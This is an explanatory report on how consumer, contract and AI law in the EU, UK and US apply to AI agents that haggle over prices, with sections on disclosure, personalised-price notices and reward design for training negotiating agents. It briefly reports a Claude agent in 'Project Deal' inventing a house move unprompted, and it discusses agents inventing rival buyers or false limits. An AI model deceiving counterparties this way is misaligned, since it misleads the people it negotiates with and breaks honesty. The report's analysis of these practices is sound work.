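Article 50 of the AI Act has the widest reach. A 2026 amendment postponed other parts of the Act, but Article 50 kept its date of 2 August, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name. A shop that only uses another company's agent doesn't have this duty. People must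 learn that they are dealing with an AI "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", as Pinsent Masons quotes from the Act, so an agent can't settle a price first and identify itself afterwards. The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the agent is an AI, but William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* calls this exception narrow.

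Article 50 applies to the conversation, whether or not the two sides haggle. AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, explains that the system must interact directly with a natural person for the rule to apply. The cheese maker is a natural person even when she is selling, so the rule should protect her. It would also require a car buyer's agent to identify itself to a salesperson in the EU. A tool like xAI's Haggle Bot is probably not covered, because an employee approves each message before it goes out.

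The AI Act also generally requires businesses to tell people when they use emotion recognition. A shop that installed a face-reading robot like the one Keskin and colleagues tested would have to tell shoppers. An agent that guesses from a shopper's wording that she is tired probably wouldn't be covered, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice.

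The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply Article 50. The Commission approved the text in July, but it takes effect only after formal adoption in every EU language. In the UK, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) advises companies to disclose that they are using AI if knowing this "might affect people's decisions".

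California's law is much narrower. It prohibits using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity" to deceive them about the content of the conversation and make a sale. A company that discloses the bot avoids liability. An agent that never mentions what it is may not break this law. An agent that makes up a house move without being told to, as a Claude agent did in Project Deal, might not break it either, because the law depends on the intent of whoever uses the bot. The law can protect businesses, but it covers only public-facing websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to a private chat between a grocer's agent and a supplier.

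### Whether a haggled price needs a notice

Under an EU directive, a trader who sells to a consumer at a distance, for example online, must tell her, before the contract binds her, if the price was personalised. The rule plainly covers an agent that bases its offers on her purchase history. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that responds only to her counteroffers, because the directive's preamble describes companies profiling consumers to assess their purchasing power.

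New York's Act doesn't mention haggling either, but its wording is broad. The New York State Senate's *Section 349-A Pricing* (2025) lists an "offer" among the things that need a notice, and defines personal data as any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. A counteroffer typed into a shopper's phone seems to qualify as personal data. State Attorney General Letitia James also appears to read the Act broadly. According to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*, she wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart in January 2026 that algorithmic pricing is personalised when it uses a consumer's behaviour and other personal data to help set the price.

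On that reading, an agent that adjusts its offers to a shopper's replies would have to show the notice beside every price it names. A shop could answer that the shopper and the agent agreed on the price together, so an algorithm didn't set it. The Act doesn't settle whether a price negotiated this way counts as one set by an algorithm.

The Act protects only people who buy for personal, family or household use, so it excludes the cheese maker and the small firms that ZipRecruiter charged different prices. It also doesn't help someone negotiating a refund. The attorney general must send a warning and give the company time to comply before seeking a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. However, Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny* notes that she doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

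Retailers challenged the Act before it took effect. In its complaint, the National Retail Federation (2025) argued that the notice forced shops to express a misleading opinion and that pricing algorithms lower prices overall. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, as Stempel reported for Reuters. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes his reasoning that the notice is "necessarily accurate", because a shop must display it only if an algorithm used personal data to set the price. The retailers appealed, and the state filed its brief in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2025) lists the appeal as pending.

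Courts may accept notices more readily than bans. In September 2026, another federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a law on rent-setting software, treating the software's price recommendations as commercial speech. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, thinks laws that restrict such recommendations are the most open to similar challenges. A New York bill that would largely ban personalised prices may soon provide a test. The governor was still deciding whether to sign it when Clark (2026) reported on it on 19 November in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*.

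Connecticut will require a more informative notice, but with a large exception. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) explains that a company doesn't have to show the notice when it uses personal data to set a discounted price, or when the price is the genuine market price. Haggling usually starts at a list price and goes down. Suppose a hotel lists a room at $300, and its agent predicts from a guest's browsing history that she won't push hard. The agent stops at $290 but would have accepted $250 from someone more stubborn. The guest pays $40 more because of her data, yet the hotel can call $290 a discount and show no notice.

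### How people react to the label

The best-known evidence that disclosing an AI reduces sales predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans*, published in 2019, Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. A bot that didn't identify itself sold as well as proficient human staff. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who were told thought the bot knew less and cared less, and they ended the call sooner. The drop was smaller among customers with experience of AI. It was also smaller when the bot identified itself later in the call, which Article 50 now rules out in the EU.

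The effect may well have shrunk, since far more people have now used AI. In a field experiment on job interviews that Jabarian and Henkel reported in 2025, 78% of applicants who were given the choice chose an AI interviewer over a human one. Most of the Walmart suppliers that Pactum's agent approached made a deal with it, although they knew it was software. Godazgar and colleagues found an 18% penalty for players labelled as AI, which is substantial but far below 80%.

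These results measure different things, so they can't show how far the effect has shrunk. A job applicant isn't haggling over a price, and many of Walmart's suppliers had no human buyer to negotiate with instead. The 18% is lost earnings in a game, not lost sales. A shop could get a better answer by labelling its agent as an AI for a random half of its customers and comparing both sales and prices between the two groups, though EU law no longer allows it to leave the other half uninformed.

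Even if shoppers react only modestly to it, disclosure can drive some away from good deals without protecting those who stay from poor ones. Suppose a mattress shop would take £800 and its agent would offer £870 to a shopper willing to pay £940. If she leaves on learning that the agent is an AI, she loses a £70 saving and the shop loses £70 above its minimum price. If she stays, gets tired and pays £920, she has learned that the agent is an AI but not that it would have accepted £50 less.

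Losing sales is still a poor reason to hide the AI. Some people dislike bargaining with software enough to give up money to avoid it, as responders did in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, and they can't act on that preference if the company conceals the AI. When people refuse because of mistaken beliefs, the company can reduce those refusals by correcting the beliefs. For example, it could tell shoppers that the AI has the same authority to lower the price as a human salesperson, if that is true.

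Disclosure can also favour the dealer over a consumer who uses an agent, if the dealer opens with a worse offer because the enquiry comes from software. This is a reason for the consumer to compare several dealers, and perhaps to let the agent keep the consumer's name and budget private.

### What a price notice leaves out

Notices about personalised prices have a weaker record than AI labels, mostly because people rarely act on them. In a laboratory experiment that the OECD ran in Ireland and Chile and published in 2021, disclosure did little to help participants recognise and understand personalised prices, and had no significant effect on what they bought. A clearer notice might work better, and real shoppers have more at stake, but a company can comply with a disclosure law without changing anyone's decision.

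New York's required notice also uses the same words whether personal data raised the price or lowered it. A shopper who haggles a mattress down to £862 would see the same notice as one who pays £920. The first shopper might reasonably take it as a warning and abandon a bargain. The retailers had a point, since personalised prices can lower the bill for most customers, as Dubé and Misra estimated for ZipRecruiter. Rakoff ruled that the notice is accurate, but customers can't tell from it whether their data lowered their price.

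A notice might do more to change companies' behaviour. ZipRecruiter capped its personalised prices partly because it feared ill will, and a company with similar worries might drop a practice it had to announce beside every price. The law would then protect even shoppers who never read a notice, though it could also take discounts away from those who benefit from personalised prices. But a company that expects customers to ignore the notice has little reason to stop personalising prices.

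### Showing what other people paid

The tired mattress shopper could judge her £920 offer much better if she knew that people who haggled last month typically paid £870. She wouldn't need to know how the agent works or what data it holds. The comparison would also show her that the agent could lower the price, though not exactly by how much.

Comparison prices are most useful to people who would otherwise accept too little. Under threshold pricing, someone who would accept almost nothing cannot tell from her own offer that others are getting more. If she saw the average, she might refuse, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's responders did more often when shown it. The agent would then earn less by singling out people who accept low offers.

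Evidence from real negotiations is encouraging. Grennan and Swanson (2020) studied American hospitals that gained access to a database of what other hospitals paid for the same supplies. The hospitals then negotiated lower prices, mainly for products they had been buying in large volumes at relatively high prices. Existing contracts limited the savings, because a hospital that discovers it is overpaying may have to wait to renegotiate. A consumer buying one mattress doesn't have that problem, but she has less bargaining power than a hospital.

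Publishing the prices that customers pay can push prices up. Denmark's competition authority began doing this for ready-mixed concrete in 1993. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because producers could see each other's discounts and had less reason to undercut one another. The danger is smaller for mattresses, which have more sellers in any one area than concrete does. Where there are only a few sellers, showing each customer a comparison privately would be safer than publishing every deal.

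A shop that chooses its own comparison can also make a poor offer look good. Suppose eight out of ten customers paid the £940 list price for a mattress and the other two haggled it down to £870. The average is £926, so an offer of £920 looks good, even though the two hagglers each paid £50 less. A fair comparison would use recent prices for the same item, separate the people who haggled from those who didn't, and show the range as well as the middle. Shoppers can't check the figures themselves, so an independent body would have to do so occasionally.

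Some sellers would respond to disclosure by giving smaller discounts, since each low price would strengthen the next shopper's case for a discount. If the range of prices became narrow enough, a seller might as well charge everyone the same price.

Comparisons are harder to make for supply contracts, because suppliers sell different things on terms that their customers keep confidential. But the grocer's agent in Rand's demonstration made one when it told the cheese maker that she was less profitable than her competitors. It could also have told her the range of payment terms those competitors had accepted, without naming them. If the agent may use other suppliers' figures to argue for a concession, the cheese maker has a good claim to see the figures that would help her resist it.

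Other people's settlements are the wrong comparison for an undisputed refund. If most customers owed £200 gave up and took £130, disclosing the £130 figure would make a poor offer look normal.

### Revealing both limits

The fullest disclosure would reveal both sides' reservation prices, so everyone could see the gains from trade. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested this with ten language models that bargained with copies of themselves over a single item. In one condition, both agents knew only whether a mutually profitable price existed, and in another they knew each other's reservation prices.

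Full disclosure helped some models reach more deals but often made the deals less equal. When GPT-5.1 agents could exchange up to four messages, they agreed 93.3% of the time with full disclosure and 70% without it. On a scale of how evenly the agents divided the gains, from 0 (one side took everything) to 1 (an equal split), GPT-5.1's average score fell from 0.84 to 0.24 with full disclosure. In a single deal, a score of 0.84 means a 70–30 split, and 0.24 means a split of about 94–6.

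The inequality was greatest when there was time for only one offer and a reply, as in an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 sellers that made the offer took 68.8% of the gains when they were told only that a deal was possible, and 97.3% when both sides had full information. In the bicycle sale, that difference would raise the price from about $88 to $99. Longer talks helped several models. Under full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's deals scored 0.92 with six messages, up from 0.24 with two.

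People would probably do better than the GPT-5.1 buyers, which were instructed to maximise their own gains, because people tend to divide the gains more equally when both sides can see them. But a company has little reason to reveal its true minimum price. A shopper can't check the figure without something like a cryptographic proof, and a false one would be worse than none. Past prices are easier to audit and show what the company has actually accepted.

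## What the law forbids in a bargain

Contract and consumer law mostly regulate how two sides reach a deal. They forbid lies, threats and some kinds of pressure, but seldom require a fair price. A shop that makes every required disclosure can usually charge whatever its customer agrees to pay. Most existing rules therefore don't restrict an agent that practises threshold pricing without lying, though they do restrict many of the tactics that go with haggling.

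### Why courts leave prices alone

English courts will enforce a contract to sell a house for £1. Judges are in a poor position to decide what a thing is worth to two strangers, and few people would rely on contracts that a court could reopen whenever one side had paid too much. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, courts can strike out such terms in consumer contracts, but they can't review whether the price was worth paying if the trader stated it in plain language.

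There are exceptions for extreme cases. Germany's civil code voids a deal in which one side exploits the other's predicament, inexperience or weak will to get something clearly out of proportion to what it gives. That is close to what philosophers mean by exploitation, but German courts usually look for a price around double the item's value. California generally limits price rises on essential goods to 10% during a declared emergency. Neither rule would probably cover a shopper who pays £920 for a mattress that others get for £870, because the difference is less than 6% and there is no emergency.

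Discrimination law can also apply to a price that both sides accepted. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a shop may not charge someone more because of her race or sex. It also may not follow a neutral rule that puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, unless it can justify the rule. An agent that learned to concede less to people with certain names could break this law without anyone intending it. The main US federal law against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent, which is much harder to establish when an agent learned from past deals. Neither law protects people merely for being tolerant or reluctant to argue.

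### Who answers for the agent

These rules still apply when a company leaves the bargaining to software. In guidance published on 9 March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, or CMA, tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as they are for an employee's. They are responsible even if another company designed the agent, so a mattress shop must answer for a haggling chatbot it rents from a supplier. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate its customers.

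Some of the guidance's advice applies directly to haggling and individual prices, though it mentions neither. Businesses should train agents not to mislead customers through what they say or leave out. They should also check an agent's behaviour regularly and fix problems quickly, especially when it deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers.

One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds. The business should make sure the agent respects customers' legal rights, such as those for faulty goods, and gets the amounts right. That rules out an opening offer of £60 to a customer who is owed £200.

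*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he had 90 days to claim a bereavement discount, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, which it called remarkable. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

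The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it applied an ordinary rule about careless misstatements. If an agent wrongly told a shopper that £920 included delivery, the shop would probably have to compensate her. She would find it harder to win damages for a lie about the shop's minimum price, because she would have to show what price she would have reached if the agent had been honest. Moffatt could point to the discounted fare he would otherwise have paid.

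### Lies and pressure in consumer bargaining

The main EU law on how businesses treat consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The UK has similar rules in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Both ban misleading and aggressive practices, and both list practices that are always unfair. The table applies these rules to an agent selling a mattress for a shop that would accept £800.

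| What the agent does | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Declines to reveal the minimum price | Lawful |
| Claims that the shop can't go below £920 | Probably misleading |
| Invents a rival buyer | Misleading if it would affect the average customer's decision |
| Falsely claims that an offer ends in ten minutes, to force a quick decision | Always unfair |
| Misstates market conditions to get a worse-than-market deal | Always unfair |
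| Tells the shopper that the owner's livelihood depends on the sale | Always unfair, even if true |
| Stops conceding just below the shopper's estimated limit | Lawful on its own |

These consumer laws make no exception for false statements about a limit, so shops have less freedom to bluff than American lawyers do. A shop could argue that everyone expects bluffing in a haggle, so a false limit wouldn't affect an average customer. That argument is weaker for an AI agent than for a salesperson, since people tend to trust an algorithm's price as precise and well informed.

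The table's last row describes threshold pricing, which misleading-practice rules barely restrict because the shopper knows the price and has heard nothing false. The rules do cover omissions, but a duty to reveal important information has never generally required sellers to disclose the lowest price they would take.

The ban on aggressive practices looks more promising, because it covers undue influence. A trader exerts undue influence by using a position of power to apply pressure that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Inside Privacy describes the directive as covering profiling that unfairly exploits vulnerabilities. But an agent that offers £920 and waits is hardly applying pressure, even if it can reliably predict that the shopper will give in. An agent that kept a tired shopper talking until midnight would be much closer to exerting undue influence.

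Under the EU rules, regulators normally ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is assumed to be "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that people often don't behave this way online. The test is particularly unsuited to threshold pricing, because the agent earns most from people who differ from the average. A trader must also consider whether a practice affects a clearly identifiable group of especially vulnerable consumers, but people who dislike arguing become identifiable as a group only once an agent has singled them out.

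These laws bind only traders. A consumer whose agent lies to a car dealer about her budget doesn't break them, though she could still be committing fraud. An ordinary person selling a used bicycle through an agent like FishBargain usually wouldn't break them either, even if the agent invented a rival buyer. The platform that supplied the agent is a trader, so a regulator would have more reason to pursue the platform than to pursue the seller.

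### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, comes closest to describing what is wrong with threshold pricing. It bans AI systems that distort people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

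Osborne Clarke explain that both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Overpaying by £50 for a mattress almost certainly isn't significant harm. The list of vulnerabilities is also short. A shopper's poverty might count as an economic situation, but her tiredness, generosity or dislike of conflict would not.

An agent that steered people in serious debt into ruinous loans would be a much clearer violation. An agent that overcharged the same poor family for groceries every week might be one too, since small losses to one household can add up. The ban is harder to apply to small losses spread across a million households, even though they would earn the company just as much.

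### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive. It would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones on digital markets. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text before it becomes law, and it would apply 12 months after it entered into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report a timetable in *Digitalregeln* under which all of it should apply by 2030 at the latest.

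Article 13 is the provision on personalised prices. EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would ban such a price only if all of these are true:

- The trader bases the price on profiling.
- It does so in a way that is "reasonably likely to cause harm".
- The consumer is a minor or vulnerable.
- The trader knows this "with reasonable certainty".

EU data protection law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like someone's behaviour or economic situation. An agent that uses a shopper's purchases and replies to estimate the highest price she would accept seems to be profiling her. An agent that starts with a high price and lowers it only when people refuse may not be profiling, because it doesn't need to evaluate anybody, but it also charges more to people who agree easily.

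Most adults would get no protection from Article 13, because they are neither minors nor vulnerable. Article 5(3) would update the test for vulnerability. The updated test covers disability, age, credulity, and any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that circumstances, and not just membership of a category, can make people vulnerable. But someone who hates haggling certainly wouldn't qualify, and someone who is just tired at the end of the day probably wouldn't either.

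The knowledge requirement narrows the ban further. A trader has no duty to process extra data to find out whether a customer is vulnerable. If an agent learns from past deals that people who write short messages late at night accept worse prices, it may charge them more without labelling any of them as distressed, though some are. The trader could then truthfully claim that it didn't know they were vulnerable. A trader that tried to identify vulnerable customers in order to treat them better would lose that defence, so Article 13 could discourage checks that would help them.

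### Manipulative agents and agents for consumers

Article 10 could do more to limit haggling agents, because it would protect every consumer. It would ban traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A shop's chat window presumably counts as an online interface. The draft leaves room for a regulator to argue that an agent manipulates consumers if it is designed to find how much unfairness each one will tolerate. It also leaves room for the shop to reply that the consumer saw a true price and was free to refuse it.

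Article 10 also refers to a list of banned designs. The list includes creating a false impression of scarcity (Dolejš, 2026, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, gave the example of a shop falsely claiming that only five items were left (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). FishBargain's random warnings that an item may sell out would be hard to defend under that rule.

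The law also bans designs that repeatedly try to make people reverse a decision. Much of haggling is asking people to reconsider after they have refused, but a new, lower price gives the buyer a fresh decision, so a normal counteroffer should be lawful. An agent that repeats the same £920 offer four times in different words might be breaking the law.

The proposal's rules on AI agents mostly concern software that acts for the consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would apply to companies offering consumers software that can make contracts for them. A shop's haggling chatbot acts for the shop, so Article 26 doesn't seem to cover it. Article 26 would cover a car-buying agent like CarEdge's if the agent could complete the purchase.

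When a consumer first used such an agent, she would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, some of them, or none. Whatever she chose, the agent would have to tell her and get her approval if its provider had a conflict of interest with the seller or would be paid for proposing the deal. An agent that earned commission from car dealers would have to ask her before buying, while one funded by its customers' fees could buy without asking if she had chosen to allow it. Dolejš reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, sees this as a way to stop agents from becoming double agents.

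A consumer could weaken her bargaining position by using the setting that lets the agent buy without asking whenever the price is below a maximum she chooses. Article 26 also covers shopping assistants that retailers provide, and a retailer that has her maximum through its assistant knows roughly her reservation price. If the assistant asked her to confirm a price just below that maximum, she could refuse the purchase but wouldn't know how much less the retailer would have accepted. Article 27 would relax some information duties when both sides use automated systems, so two agents could agree on a price with less disclosure than a person would receive.

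In August 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity. The court held, on the evidence before it, that the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal computer fraud law. The ruling gives shoppers a better chance of using their own agents on a seller's website, but it doesn't affect the prices they find there.

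### What critics and industry want changed

Consumer groups had asked for more on prices. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), from BEUC, the umbrella body for Europe's consumer organisations, recommended restricting personalised pricing and requiring businesses to switch off personalised offers by default. It also called for the law to recognise that any consumer can be vulnerable online. The day before publication, BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) supported the proposal and urged lawmakers not to weaken it.

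Others doubt that the law can sort people into average and vulnerable. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) writes for the campaign group European Digital Rights that exhaustion, loneliness or financial pressure can change how anyone responds, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them. Her point about exhaustion applies to the tired mattress shopper. She welcomes the list of banned designs but thinks the proposal still leaves people to do too much of the work of protecting themselves.

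The technology industry has the opposite complaint, which Peters (2026) presents in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* as the position of CCIA Europe, a trade association. CCIA calls the new definition of vulnerability vague and warns that companies might have to monitor customers' behaviour and process sensitive data to apply it. This concern is somewhat justified for the general rules, under which a company should reasonably foresee a customer's vulnerability, but much less so for Article 13, which explicitly requires no extra data. CCIA also objects that the proposal duplicates existing laws that governments have not yet properly enforced.

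Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, defended the plan, saying it makes it harder "to do business unfairly" (Foo and Biesemans, 2026, *EU threatens significant fines for unfair online trade practices*). Companies could face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handled itself.

### The United States

American federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the ban. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. That covers inventing a rival buyer. It probably also covers lying about the lowest price the seller will accept, if a reasonable shopper would take the claim seriously.

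Honest threshold pricing would have to be unfair instead, and the FTC must show three things to prove that:

- **The practice causes substantial injury.** Losing £50 is not much, but the FTC has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial.
- **Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.** The shop would point out that the shopper could have gone elsewhere. The FTC could answer that nobody can avoid a practice they don't know about.
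- **The benefits don't outweigh the injury.** The shop would argue that personalised prices let other people pay less. ZipRecruiter's figures support that for most customers, but in the Fehr and Schmidt example threshold pricing mainly takes money from people who would have bought anyway.

The FTC could therefore make a respectable case, particularly on the third point, but it would be a new use of an old law.

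American courts can also refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. They usually look for both a lack of meaningful choice and grossly one-sided terms. In *Jones v. Star Credit* (1969), a New York court used this rule to help a couple on welfare who had agreed to pay $900, before credit charges, for a freezer worth at most $300. Claims based on price alone rarely succeed, and a mattress at £920 is far less overpriced than that freezer.

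States have started to restrict personalised prices more directly. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 446, would have stopped businesses from using electronic surveillance to set customised prices, but legislators narrowed it to grocery shops and did not pass it that year. In 2026 Maryland adopted restrictions on food retailers and delivery services, and a much broader bill is pending in New York.

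These laws and bills target the use of personal data. New York's disclosure law seems to count a shopper's counteroffers as personal data, and a broad ban that did the same could outlaw haggling by any agent that responds to them. If a ban didn't cover counteroffers, an agent could still find a shopper's limit by making offers and seeing which ones she refuses. A ban on threshold pricing would have to distinguish responding to a counteroffer from using it to estimate how much unfairness someone will tolerate.

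### Suppliers

Consumer law does not protect the cheese maker, because she is selling in the course of business. She can still sue over lies. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm* (1952), a Massachusetts landlord got a business tenant to agree to a higher rent by falsely claiming to have a firm offer from someone else. The state's highest court held that this was more than sales talk and that the tenant could sue for deceit. A grocer's agent that falsely claimed another cheese maker had offered a lower price would expose the grocer to a similar risk.

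A small cheese maker's best protection against bad terms is a 2019 EU directive on unfair trading practices in food supply. It protects smaller suppliers from buyers in a higher turnover band, so a cheese maker with sales of $100,000 a year is protected against any buyer with a turnover above €2 million. The directive bans some practices outright, including short-notice cancellations of perishable orders and retaliation against suppliers who complain.

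The directive also limits how long a buyer may delay payment, to 30 days for perishable food and 60 days for other food. In Pactum's demonstration, the imaginary cheese maker agreed to wait 60 days instead of 30. Under the directive, her agreement would be invalid if she made fresh mozzarella, which spoils within 30 days, but valid if she made a hard cheese that keeps for months. Adding 35 days to the original 30 would exceed the limit for either cheese. An agent can apply a rule like this without knowing how much delay the supplier can tolerate, which makes it far easier to follow than a general duty to be fair.

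The rules on payment are less strict outside the food trade. The EU's 2011 directive on late payment limits payment terms between businesses to 60 days, unless they expressly agree to longer terms that are not grossly unfair to the supplier. A buyer's agent can therefore make later payment lawful by getting the supplier to agree to such terms.

Neither directive sets a fair price for cheese. Spanish law goes further and requires buyers in the food chain to pay at least a supplier's actual production cost. That would prevent some of the losses that weak agents agreed to in simulations, but a supplier who just covers her costs gets almost none of the gains. French commercial law also makes a business liable for obtaining an advantage from a trading partner in return for nothing, or for something of clearly disproportionate value. A grocer whose agent asked for 35 extra days and offered nothing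 in return would clearly be open to a claim under this rule.

English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith, which might have covered what these rules miss. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords called such a duty "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". American commercial law requires good faith in carrying out a contract, but not generally in negotiating it. French law requires both sides to negotiate in good faith and share decisive information, but it exempts their estimates of what the deal is worth, so even in France the grocer needn't reveal how much more it would have paid.

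The UK's largest grocers have a stricter duty under a code of practice for supermarkets, which a specialist regulator enforces. They must deal with suppliers fairly and lawfully, in good faith and without duress, and recognise suppliers' need for certainty about risks and costs. The code doesn't mention AI, but it would be hard to reconcile with an agent that used a small supplier's dependence on the grocer to find the worst terms she would accept.

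### One shopper under each system

Suppose a shop lists a mattress at £940 but would accept as little as £800. Its agent estimates from a shopper's past purchases and her replies that she will refuse to pay more than £925, so it offers her the mattress for £920 and she accepts. It would have sold the mattress to a more stubborn person for £870. The agent says nothing false, and the shop gives every notice the law requires. The table also includes two variations of this case.

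| | As described | The agent also claims that the shop can't go lower | The shop knows that a crisis over debt has impaired her judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Possibly an aggressive practice |
| EU today | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful | Possibly an aggressive practice; the AI Act applies only if the harm is significant |
| EU under the proposal | Lawful under Article 13; arguable under Article 10 | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if the price is likely to harm her |
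| US federal law | Probably lawful, though the FTC could argue unfairness | Deceptive if a reasonable shopper would believe it | Possibly unfair, but £920 is too low to be unconscionable |

The answer in the last column depends on how courts would read "harm" in Article 13. If an extra £50 counts, the ban would protect her from ordinary overcharging. If harm means something like falling further into debt, the ban might not apply. American state law could change the answer in the first column. A broad ban on personalised prices would probably cover the agent's use of her past purchases, but Maryland's restrictions wouldn't, because a mattress shop doesn't sell food.

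In practice, she is unlikely to bring a case. She doesn't know about the £870 price, and few people would sue over £50 even if they knew. Regulators are better placed to act because they can demand a company's records. To prove threshold pricing, they would need the agent's offers to similar shoppers and its estimates about each of them. A shop that never saved those estimates would have only the prices to hand over.

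## Training and testing agents to bargain acceptably

A regulator who suspects unfair pricing has to infer it from an agent's offers, but the company that builds the agent can shape those offers through training. In reinforcement learning, the agent negotiates thousands of times and gets a numerical reward after each attempt. Training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely, so the reward formula determines which deals count as successes.

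### Three rewards for one sale

Suppose a company trains an agent to sell the bicycle. The seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay $100. At a price of p, the seller gains x = p − 60 and the buyer gains y = 100 − p. The company could use any of three rewards:

- the seller's profit alone: x
- joint gain: x + y
- profit minus a penalty for inequality: x − w × |x − y|, where w sets the size of the penalty

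The third is Fehr and Schmidt's formula with equal weights for being behind and being ahead. The table uses a weight of 0.75.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Profit alone | Joint gain | Profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 | −5 |
| $80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| $90 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| $99 | 39 | 1 | 39 | 40 | 10.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

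An agent rewarded only for profit does best by charging the highest price the buyer will accept, which is $90 if she insists on a quarter of the gains. Training it this way can therefore produce threshold pricing even if the company never mentions her sense of fairness.

Joint gain is $40 at every price, so the second reward gives the agent a reason to close the deal but no reason to prefer $80 to $99. This reward matters more when the two sides bargain over several terms. The 35-day payment delay cost the cheese maker $960 and earned the grocer $480, so a grocer's agent trained on profit would ask for the delay, while one trained on joint gain would not.

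The third reward is highest at $80 only if w, the weight on the inequality penalty, is above 0.5. Above $80, each extra dollar on the price adds $1 to the seller's gain and $2 to the inequality, so the reward changes by 1 − 2w. With a weight of 0.75, the agent loses 50 cents of reward per extra dollar, but with a weight of 0.4 it gains 20 cents and still does best by charging as much as it can. A company could therefore truthfully say that it penalises inequality even though its agent aims for the same price as before.

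Calculating the last two rewards requires both sides' limits, which are available in a simulation but not in a real market, so there the agent has to rely on habits it learned in training. None of the three reward formulas penalises lying.

### Early tests with people

Researchers have trained agents with similar rewards and tested them with people, but the main experiments are old. They used small neural networks built for a single game, which were far less capable than today's language models.

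*Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) trained agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause helped or hurt each side by a different amount. Selfish agents received their own points as a reward. Prosocial agents received theirs only if both sides gained and no other deal could have helped one side without hurting the other. Otherwise they lost half a point, where the best possible score was 1. Both types also lost half a point if they failed to reach a deal.

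The agents then played 38 of the researchers' colleagues. The last two columns count only games that ended in a deal and leave out ties.

| Agent | Training partner | Deals reached | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Agent scored more | Person scored more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 73.8% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72.3% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 68.5% | 20.6% |
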